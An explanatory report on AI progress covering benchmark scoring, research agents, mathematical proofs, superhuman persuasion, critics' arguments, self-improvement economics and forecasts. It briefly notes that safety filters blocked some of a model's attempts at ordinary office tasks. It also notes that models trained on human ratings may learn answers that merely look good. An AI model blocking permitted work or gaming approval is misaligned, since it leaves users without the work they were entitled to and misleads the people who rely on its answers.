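Later scores on the same measure are about twice as high. Epoch AI counts a task as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and there are about 27 per task. Companies often advertise the partial score, the average share of checkpoints passed. For example, OpenAI gives 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which Steel.dev, a site that tracks AI test results, lists as a partial score on a subset of the tasks. The table gives both measures, with later results from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page and Anthropic's system card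 for Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Who ran the test | Tasks fully completed | Partial score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yuan and colleagues | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, lower of two entries at maximum effort | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, revised tasks | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, revised tasks | 41.7% | 77.9% |
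| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, higher of two entries at maximum effort | 44.3% | 77.7% |

The three results for Opus 5 differ by up to 13 points, even though all come from its maximum setting for reasoning effort. The designers changed the tasks and the grading in August, and Anthropic made further fixes, so some of the rise since June probably comes from a better test. Even so, 31.4% is about one and a half times the result for Opus 4.8 at its own maximum setting, which suggests real progress within a few months.

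### Research without a set goal

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI agent research questions to answer, whereas most tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble what a model was trained on. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own computing, extra processors for experiments and full web access. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

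The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no signal could work. Both found the writing very hard to follow.

The agents started well, with ideas similar to the original authors'. But they tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half their computing budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the drafts weren't good enough and identified many of the faults the human reviewers later found. The agents needed to redesign the experiments, but they added caveats instead.

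The engineering went much better. The agents repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Nine of the study's 11 collaborators had misjudged which part would be hard, expecting before the results came in that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. However, some faults didn't depend on the graders' preferences: the agent's papers broke the conference's page limit, and one had no figures in its main text. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures. Newer models have since done impressive work on better-defined questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's model solved two open problems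 in the physics of black holes. Those problems were already defined, whereas Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide what would count as an answer.

### Paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, including animation, architectural drawings and data analysis. People judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agents' work, and the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. This result dates from October 2025, before the release of any model in the table above, so it is a starting point and not a description of current systems.

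Models score higher on recent tests of office work, but the scores are still modest. The best models pass between 18% and 46% of tasks on six tests that Snorkel AI lists as its own, in fields such as insurance, manufacturing and law. Scores can rise quickly. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows across many applications, Claude Fable 5 scored 17%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31%, and by November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54%.

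A legal test shows how much the scoring rule matters. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 met 91% of the criteria on more than 1,200 legal tasks but met every criterion on only 19% of them. A typical task has 56 criteria. If failures were spread at random, the model would complete such a task perfectly about

0.91⁵⁶ ≈ 0.5%

of the time. The actual figure is far higher, so the failures must be concentrated in some tasks. This is better for users than random errors, provided they can tell in advance which tasks are the difficult ones.

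### Robots

Language models have long been weak at physical work, but their results on one test of it improved sharply in November 2026. The test, RoboDojo, measures how well a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports a score of 64.9% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.6% for Fable 5.1, which had come out ten weeks earlier.

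Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model also beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic's video shows real robots solving a puzzle cube and unscrewing a bottle cap under the model's control. The company chose what to show, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes real objects hard to handle, such as slippery surfaces and worn parts. The gain came in a general model, partly on tasks for which Anthropic says it had no explicit training, so it is some evidence that skills transfer to physical work, though none of this is evidence that a robot could clean an unfamiliar house.

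### How faulty tests mislead

A faulty test can make models look better or worse than they are. Two audits by OpenAI found that SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, has done both.

In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 programmers to check 1,699 of the problems in SWE-bench. They found many with vague instructions, or with tests that could reject a correct repair, and the company discarded 68% of the sample. It kept 500 problems and called the new set SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33% on the new set and 16% on the original, though some of the rise may have come from removing hard problems along with the faulty ones.

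In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all ones that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those audited, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, still had tests that rejected correct repairs. If those tests rejected every ordinary correct answer, a perfect programmer would score only 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. A model that remembers the original repair can even pass a test that rejects other correct repairs. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

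When networks' scores on a test stop improving, the only questions they still get wrong may be faulty ones, and a high score may reflect memorised answers. New questions address memorisation but can still be faulty. Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished research to rule out memorised answers, and OSWorld 2.0's designers had people and several AI systems attempt the tasks to find faults in the scoring.

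### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine needs a model of how the world works, learned largely from video and other sensory data, to predict the results of its actions and make plans.

One of his arguments is about errors. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, and these chances are independent, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability

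(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token had a 0.1% chance of making an answer irretrievably wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. Yet models now solve hard mathematics problems with tens of thousands of tokens of working. The argument assumes that errors can't be corrected. If a model noticed and corrected 99% of its errors, a 10,000-token answer would be right about 90% of the time. Accumulating errors are still a real danger in work where agents rarely check themselves, as on OSWorld 2.0, but the argument doesn't set a fixed limit.

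LeCun also predicted, in a 2022 interview, that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. Language models were answering such questions within about a year. His broader claim, that physical skill needs more than text, has held up better, since today's leading models also learn from images. But Fable 5.2's robotics result counts somewhat against his view, because the model was developed from a language model and beat most of the specialised robot controllers.

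### Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable because they learn statistical patterns and don't reason with explicit rules. He expects them to keep inventing facts and making mistakes that no competent person would make. He wants engineers to combine neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow rules exactly.

His prediction that errors would persist has been right so far. But in March 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and the progress since then is strong evidence against that. He credits much of that progress to tools such as code interpreters, which are symbolic programs. This is a fair point about how AI products are designed, but it weakens any claim that the industry's approach must fail, since companies can keep adding such tools.

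Marcus has also made checkable predictions. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that by 2029 AI would manage fewer than three of five tasks. These included working as a competent cook in any kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of faultless code from a description, and converting mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a program can check. The cooking task still looks far off, but his prediction about proofs no longer looks safe. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 converted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, although this doesn't show that it can convert any proof.

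Repeated trials measure reliability more directly. On Toolathlon, a set of 108 office tasks, Fable 5.1 succeeded in 77.8% of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 77.8% chance of success, it would succeed three times in a row on about 47% of tasks. It did so on 73.1%, and it failed all three times on 18.5%. Most of its failures on this test therefore came from tasks it failed every time, and a user who has seen it do a task correctly can be fairly confident that it will do so again.

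The overall Toolathlon score has hardly moved, however. Opus 4.8 scored 79.9% and Opus 5 scored 80.6%, both slightly above the newer Fable 5.1. This might be the kind of persistent failure that Marcus expects. It might also be a fault in the test, since Anthropic says a few of the automatic checks are wrong, and its safety filters stopped some of Fable 5.1's attempts. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to examine the tasks that every model fails.

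### Chollet on learning new skills

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, argues that skill at a task is not intelligence, because a developer can produce skill by supplying enough practice data. His 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience. If two programs play a new game equally well, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

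In ARC-AGI-1, the first of Chollet's tests, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. Chollet expected ordinary language models to do badly, however large they became, and for about five years he was right. GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored about 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 76%, and Chollet accepted this as a breakthrough. Fable 5.1 has since scored 97.5% on that test and 90% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which uses unfamiliar games, rose from almost zero within six months.

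Chollet's distinction between skill and learning still holds despite these results, since practice on similar puzzles may explain part of the high scores, but models have not taken long to do well on his tests. He has suggested a good standard for deciding when AI has general intelligence, which is that people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, the first score on each new test is more informative than the final score on an old one.

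### Attempts at a proof

Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that learning from data cannot produce human-like AI in any practical amount of time. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the proof and argues that it fails.

The proof imagines an engineer with ideal conditions, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a source D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a set limit, that does slightly better than chance:

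Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that are human-like in situation s. If 10 of 1,000 possible replies would pass as human, a random guess works 1% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a small margin ε. The size of the situations is n.

Van Rooij and colleagues connect this to a problem that computer scientists already believe is intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows out of control as the problem gets larger. In that problem, someone receives examples of yes-or-no questions with their answers. Either a short program can predict every answer, or no short program can do much better than guessing, and the task is to find out which. A method that could always solve the engineer's problem would also solve this one, because one could run it on the examples and check whether the resulting program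 beat chance. Since no fast method should exist for this problem, none should exist for the engineer's problem either.

Guerzhoy objects to the word "always". The argument works only if the engineer's method has to succeed for every source of examples that a computer could generate quickly. Human behaviour is one particular source, and it has a lot of structure. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and photographs contain objects with edges and surfaces. A method could learn from people and still fail on a source designed to be unlearnable, such as one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic code.

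Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that nobody can train a network to label the photographs in the ImageNet collection, but researchers did this in 2012. The proof would even rule out training a network to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour is hard to learn. They would also have to account for networks whose design suits the data, as convolutional networks suit images. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that the proof can't be repaired, or that human-like AI is possible. Language models also predict what people write far better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with a theorem that is supposed to rule out even a small advantage over guessing, though it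 doesn't make the models human-like in general.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make a different claim of impossibility, arguing that no mathematical model can capture the behaviour of complex systems such as people, and that intelligent behaviour takes place in open-ended environments where the past can be a poor guide to the future. Defenders of AI often reply that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, or that a computer can in principle simulate any physical process. Landgrebe and Smith reject this reply, which is weak because the existence of a suitable network doesn't mean that training will find it. But they seem to hold machines to too high a standard. People cope with an unpredictable world without an exact model of it, and an intelligent machine might too.

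Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss rising scores, because training data can contain the answers and test questions can be faulty. The SWE-bench audits support this criticism for that benchmark. But leaked answers can't explain all the progress, since Kirgis and colleagues' agents did all the engineering for research questions whose answers had never been published.

### What AI researchers expect

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. The 475 respondents were mostly academics and had chosen to take part, so they may not represent the people who build the largest models. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague, so someone who expected success from reinforcement learning and better memory could have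 answered either way.

In an earlier survey of about 480 researchers in language processing, conducted in 2022, only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field. Respondents had guessed that 47% would agree. Language models have since taken over much of the field, which suggests that the majority was too sceptical, but they also needed new training methods. Both surveys are better evidence that most researchers lack confidence in pure scaling than that those researchers are right.

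### What would point to a fundamental limit?

A single failure, however silly, is weak evidence of a limit, because the next model may not repeat it. A failure would be much stronger evidence if it stayed about the same through several generations of models while developers tried hard to fix it, on a test that people can pass and auditors have checked. The incomplete tasks on OSWorld 2.0, the ARC puzzles and the simulated robot don't meet those conditions so far. Toolathlon might, once someone has checked the remaining tasks.

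Whether extra effort reduces a failure also helps to show its cause. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 completed about 13% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps, so extra steps alone didn't help. Later models did better with the same 500-step limit, so the obstacle was something about GPT-5.5 that developers were able to reduce. If new models, new training methods and more computation all stopped helping at about the same level of performance, the most likely explanation would be a limit of the whole approach.

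Critics who say the approach can't succeed would also have to say in advance what it includes. A text-only network with fixed weights may well have limits that a system with cameras, tools and lasting memory does not. If critics count every addition as abandoning the approach, their claim can't be refuted and is no help in predicting what AI companies will be able to build.

Research judgement is a good ability to test next. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and stronger models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those agents design better experiments and the original authors accept the agents' papers, the failures of 2026 were probably temporary. If the agents still drop their best ideas within hours and answer criticism with caveats, while their engineering keeps improving, there will be a considerably stronger case for a deeper problem.

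## Could these networks surpass people across the board?

AI systems already do better than experts at some intellectual tasks, including a few open problems in mathematics and short written debates about politics. They are not yet equal to people at most tasks, and no system comes close to beating the best people at nearly all of them. AI could reach that level by several routes that don't involve copying a brain. The fastest would be AI that improves AI, but an estimate from September 2026 suggests this process is not yet strong enough to keep accelerating by itself.

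### Three claims about surpassing people

Someone who says that AI will surpass people may mean that it will be:

- better than experts at some tasks
- as good as people at most cognitive tasks, including unfamiliar ones
- better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks

A system can have many superhuman skills and still be worse than people at most tasks, because most work needs several abilities at once. If a system is superhuman at nine steps of a job but gets the tenth wrong half the time, it completes only half the jobs correctly.

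Current systems fall short of people at some kinds of work. No model in the results above fully completed more than 45% of OSWorld 2.0's office tasks. The AI agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did the engineering for two research papers but chose poor experiments. The strongest recent evidence of superhuman ability comes from mathematics and persuasion.

### Open problems in mathematics

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) turns 68 of them into a test. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 that were open in August 2026, looking for the most difficult and interesting. A model gets one attempt at each problem and can spend up to $300 and 72 hours on it. It has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer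 check every step.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, with bigger budgets and several tries per problem. These raised the total to five but cost more than $220,000, about 11 times as much as the official run. Astra solved one of the five in all six attempts and another in all four attempts. All 172 attempts at problems outside those five failed.

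No mathematician had solved any of these problems, so Astra's score of 3% doesn't put it below people. Solving two of the 68 is a superhuman result. The test may also underestimate what Astra can prove, since translating a proof into Lean can be a huge job in itself. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October, many of them in a mass release of proofs by OpenAI.

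On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published that release, which contains 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. An unreleased model produced them after being given about 4,000 problems, and each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims complete solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 claimed complete solutions, or about 6% of the problems the model tried.

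The best-known result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had never excluded zeros from any strip of constant width beside that line. The model's proof excludes every zero with a real part above 7/8. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal. The proof has a Lean version, which someone outside OpenAI has also checked. But OpenAI did not use its standard procedure for this problem, so the result probably took much more than three hours of computing.

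### How far have people checked the proofs?

Computers have checked fewer than half of OpenAI's main results. About 42% have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* puts the share at about a third. Experts must check the rest by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious.

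A Lean proof can also mislead. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement typed into it, but a person still has to check that this is the statement mathematicians care about. Four days after the release, nobody had done this for OpenAI's results, according to Leech and colleagues. In September OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean code did not match the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, but not the one the paper describes.

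Outsiders can check even less of some later claims. On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof from the public while five physicists examine it.

Even if a fifth of the claimed complete solutions in the October release were wrong, the nearly 190 left would be enough to show that AI can beat experts at finding proofs. They would be weaker evidence that it can do the rest of a mathematician's work. Some of the manuscripts are so badly written that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Several mathematicians suspect that the model came up with some of the questions, which would be evidence of a broader ability, but OpenAI has not said whether it did. It also hasn't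 published the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell what kinds of problem are still beyond it.

### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and earned bonuses for doing well. They raised agreement by 8.3 points and AI raised it by about 13, both compared with a chat about something unrelated.

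Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. But when the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed, its lead disappeared. Normally it replied in under a second and wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say in a short time.

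AI was also better at getting people to act. In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. After 5 to 10 months, AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The experiments also used only text, so they don't show whether AI could out-persuade a good speaker in person. Persuasion is a less specialised skill than chess, but being better at it in short text conversations is still evidence about only one kind of task.

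### Speed and copies

The persuasion study shows how speed alone can produce a superhuman result. An AI that reasoned only as well as a good lawyer could still outperform any lawyer on a case with a million documents to review by the next day.

A company can also run many copies of a model at once. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that a large group of its AI agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days, writing about 13 million lines of code. Quanta Magazine reports that by 9 November the company could do the same job in 30 hours, nearly nine times as fast. If each copy works ten times as fast as a person, 1,000 copies can do 10,000 years of human work in a year. Copies can also pool what they learn in training, which people can't do.

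But some work is hard to divide among copies. A month-long experiment takes a month no matter how many copies there are. Copies of the same model also share its blind spots, so a thousand copies of KataGo would all lose to the same ring of stones. More attempts help only if each has some chance of succeeding. Epoch's extra attempts on the Erdős problems multiplied the cost by 11 but raised the number of solutions only from two to five.

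### Are models limited by the people they learn from?

One objection is that a model trained on human work can't do better than the people who produced it. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, mistakes included. A model trained only on physics papers from before 1900 would get its best score by repeating the errors of the time, even if it could detect them.

This limits pure imitation, but a model can sometimes beat each of the people it imitates. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang and colleagues trained a network on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, which is roughly beginner level. When the network always chose the move to which it assigned the highest probability, it played at about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes, so their most common move is often better than any one player's typical move. Majority votes work the same way. If 11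 people each have a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time. The effect disappeared when Zhang and colleagues trained a network on games by players rated up to 1,500, probably because those players' mistakes were less varied, and a vote can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

A model can also combine knowledge that no single person has. Few mathematicians know number theory, probability and computer science well enough to notice that a method from one field would solve a problem in another.

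The best answer to the objection is that training doesn't have to rely on imitation. AlphaZero surpassed human players by learning from the results of its own games. In mathematics, a program can reward any proof that Lean accepts, even one nobody has thought of. OpenAI's formally checked results show that a model that started from human text can go beyond it, since nobody had a solution for it to copy.

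The objection is stronger where no program can check the answer, because companies then often train models on people's ratings. It's usually easier to recognise good work than to produce it, so a model can still become better at the task than its raters. But it can also learn to produce answers that merely look good. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how much it changed people's opinions better than the number of accurate claims did. A model trained to win people's approval might therefore become superhuman at persuasion before it surpassed people at giving correct answers.

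### AI that improves AI

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed every person in intelligence could design even better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". If AI got good enough at AI research, it could find ways to overcome its own weaknesses without its makers having to solve each one, and each improvement would make it better at finding the next.

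METR investigated Anthropic and found that AI is already clearly speeding up this research. But people still do or supervise much of the work. OpenAI's agents need help with most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Naam puts the 80% horizon for their real work, meaning the length of task they can complete with 80% reliability, in the range of minutes.

The parts of a research project that AI can't do limit how much faster the whole project can go. Suppose AI makes 80% of a project ten times faster and leaves the other 20% as it was. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project would go only five times faster. The failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed suggest that people still have to choose the experiments. If so, that choice could become the bottleneck.

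### When growth accelerates and when it fades

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI research could keep accelerating without more researchers or computers. They measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, A. If A doubles, training a model to the same level of ability takes half as much computation. Between 2019 and 2026, the computation needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year.

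A simple version of their model is

dA/dt = c·A^ε

The left side is the speed of improvement, and c is a constant. The exponent ε is the percentage by which that speed rises when A rises by 1%. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c·A^(ε−1). This rate falls as A grows if ε is less than 1, stays the same if ε is 1, and rises if ε is more than 1.

The table shows how many months each doubling of A would take if the first took a year.

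| ε | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | 48 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |

In the top row, each advance helps with the next, but not enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find, so progress slows. In the bottom row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 41 months. No real system could be infinitely efficient, so ε would have to fall at some point.

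In the model, ε is the sum of two effects:

ε = (direct effect of A on further improvement) + (effect of A on AI's ability × effect of that ability on research)

As a made-up example, suppose the direct effect is 0.3, a 1% rise in A raises AI's ability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in ability speeds up research by 0.8%. Then ε is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, and growth gradually slows. If AI became twice as useful in research, ε would be 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 1.1, and each doubling would take about 7% less time than the one before. A shortage of human judgement, data or computers for experiments could bring ε back below 1.

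Good's argument therefore has a gap. Even if AI did all the research, progress would slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than AI's ability to find them. Economists have found an exponent well below 1 in industries from farming to computer chips, where growth has depended on ever more research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate how strong the feedback is now. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%, and they roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Research productivity would double every five points at 15%, and every eight points at 9%.

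That is some evidence against an intelligence explosion already under way, but the estimate is fragile because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and people can be bad at judging this. In an experiment that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Current tools are much better, but similar misjudgements could still distort the figures. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect of AI on research has been growing, so the gap could close soon.

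Self-sustaining acceleration also might not improve every ability. AI could rapidly get better at making training cheaper, which is easy to measure, without getting better at diplomacy or running a hospital. Conversely, AI could become superhuman across the board without such acceleration, as long as companies kept adding researchers, data and computers, though it would take longer.

### Forecasts and what they count

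Forecasts of general or superhuman AI differ partly because forecasters define the milestone differently. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the wording of the question made a large difference. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job.

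The table compares those answers with forecasts from three other sources. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts. The AI Futures Project, led by Kokotajlo, publishes detailed scenarios. Metaculus is a website where anyone can make predictions.

| Forecast | What counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2047 |
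| Researchers, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Even chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, late 2025 | "Rapid" progress, in which AI outdoes any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks | About 23% by 2030 |
| AI Futures, April 2025 | AI is much better than the best person at every cognitive task | End of 2027, in its scenario |
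| Metaculus, early 2025 | One system passes a two-hour conversation test against expert judges, assembles a model car, and does well on exam and programming questions | Median of about 2031 |

The AI Futures milestone is the only one in the table that clearly requires AI to beat the best people at everything. Its date comes from a scenario, and Kokotajlo's own median for general AI at the time was 2028. Metaculus sets a much lower standard. A system could pass all the required tests without being able to manage a project or do original research, so the Metaculus forecast of 2031 doesn't conflict with a much later date for superhuman AI.

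All these forecasts came before the mathematics results of autumn 2026. Those results should bring forward forecasts that depend on mathematical research, but they are much weaker evidence about when AI will assemble a car or do every job. Forecasters have underestimated AI in mathematics before. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an average chance of 8.6% of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and forecasters with excellent records gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.
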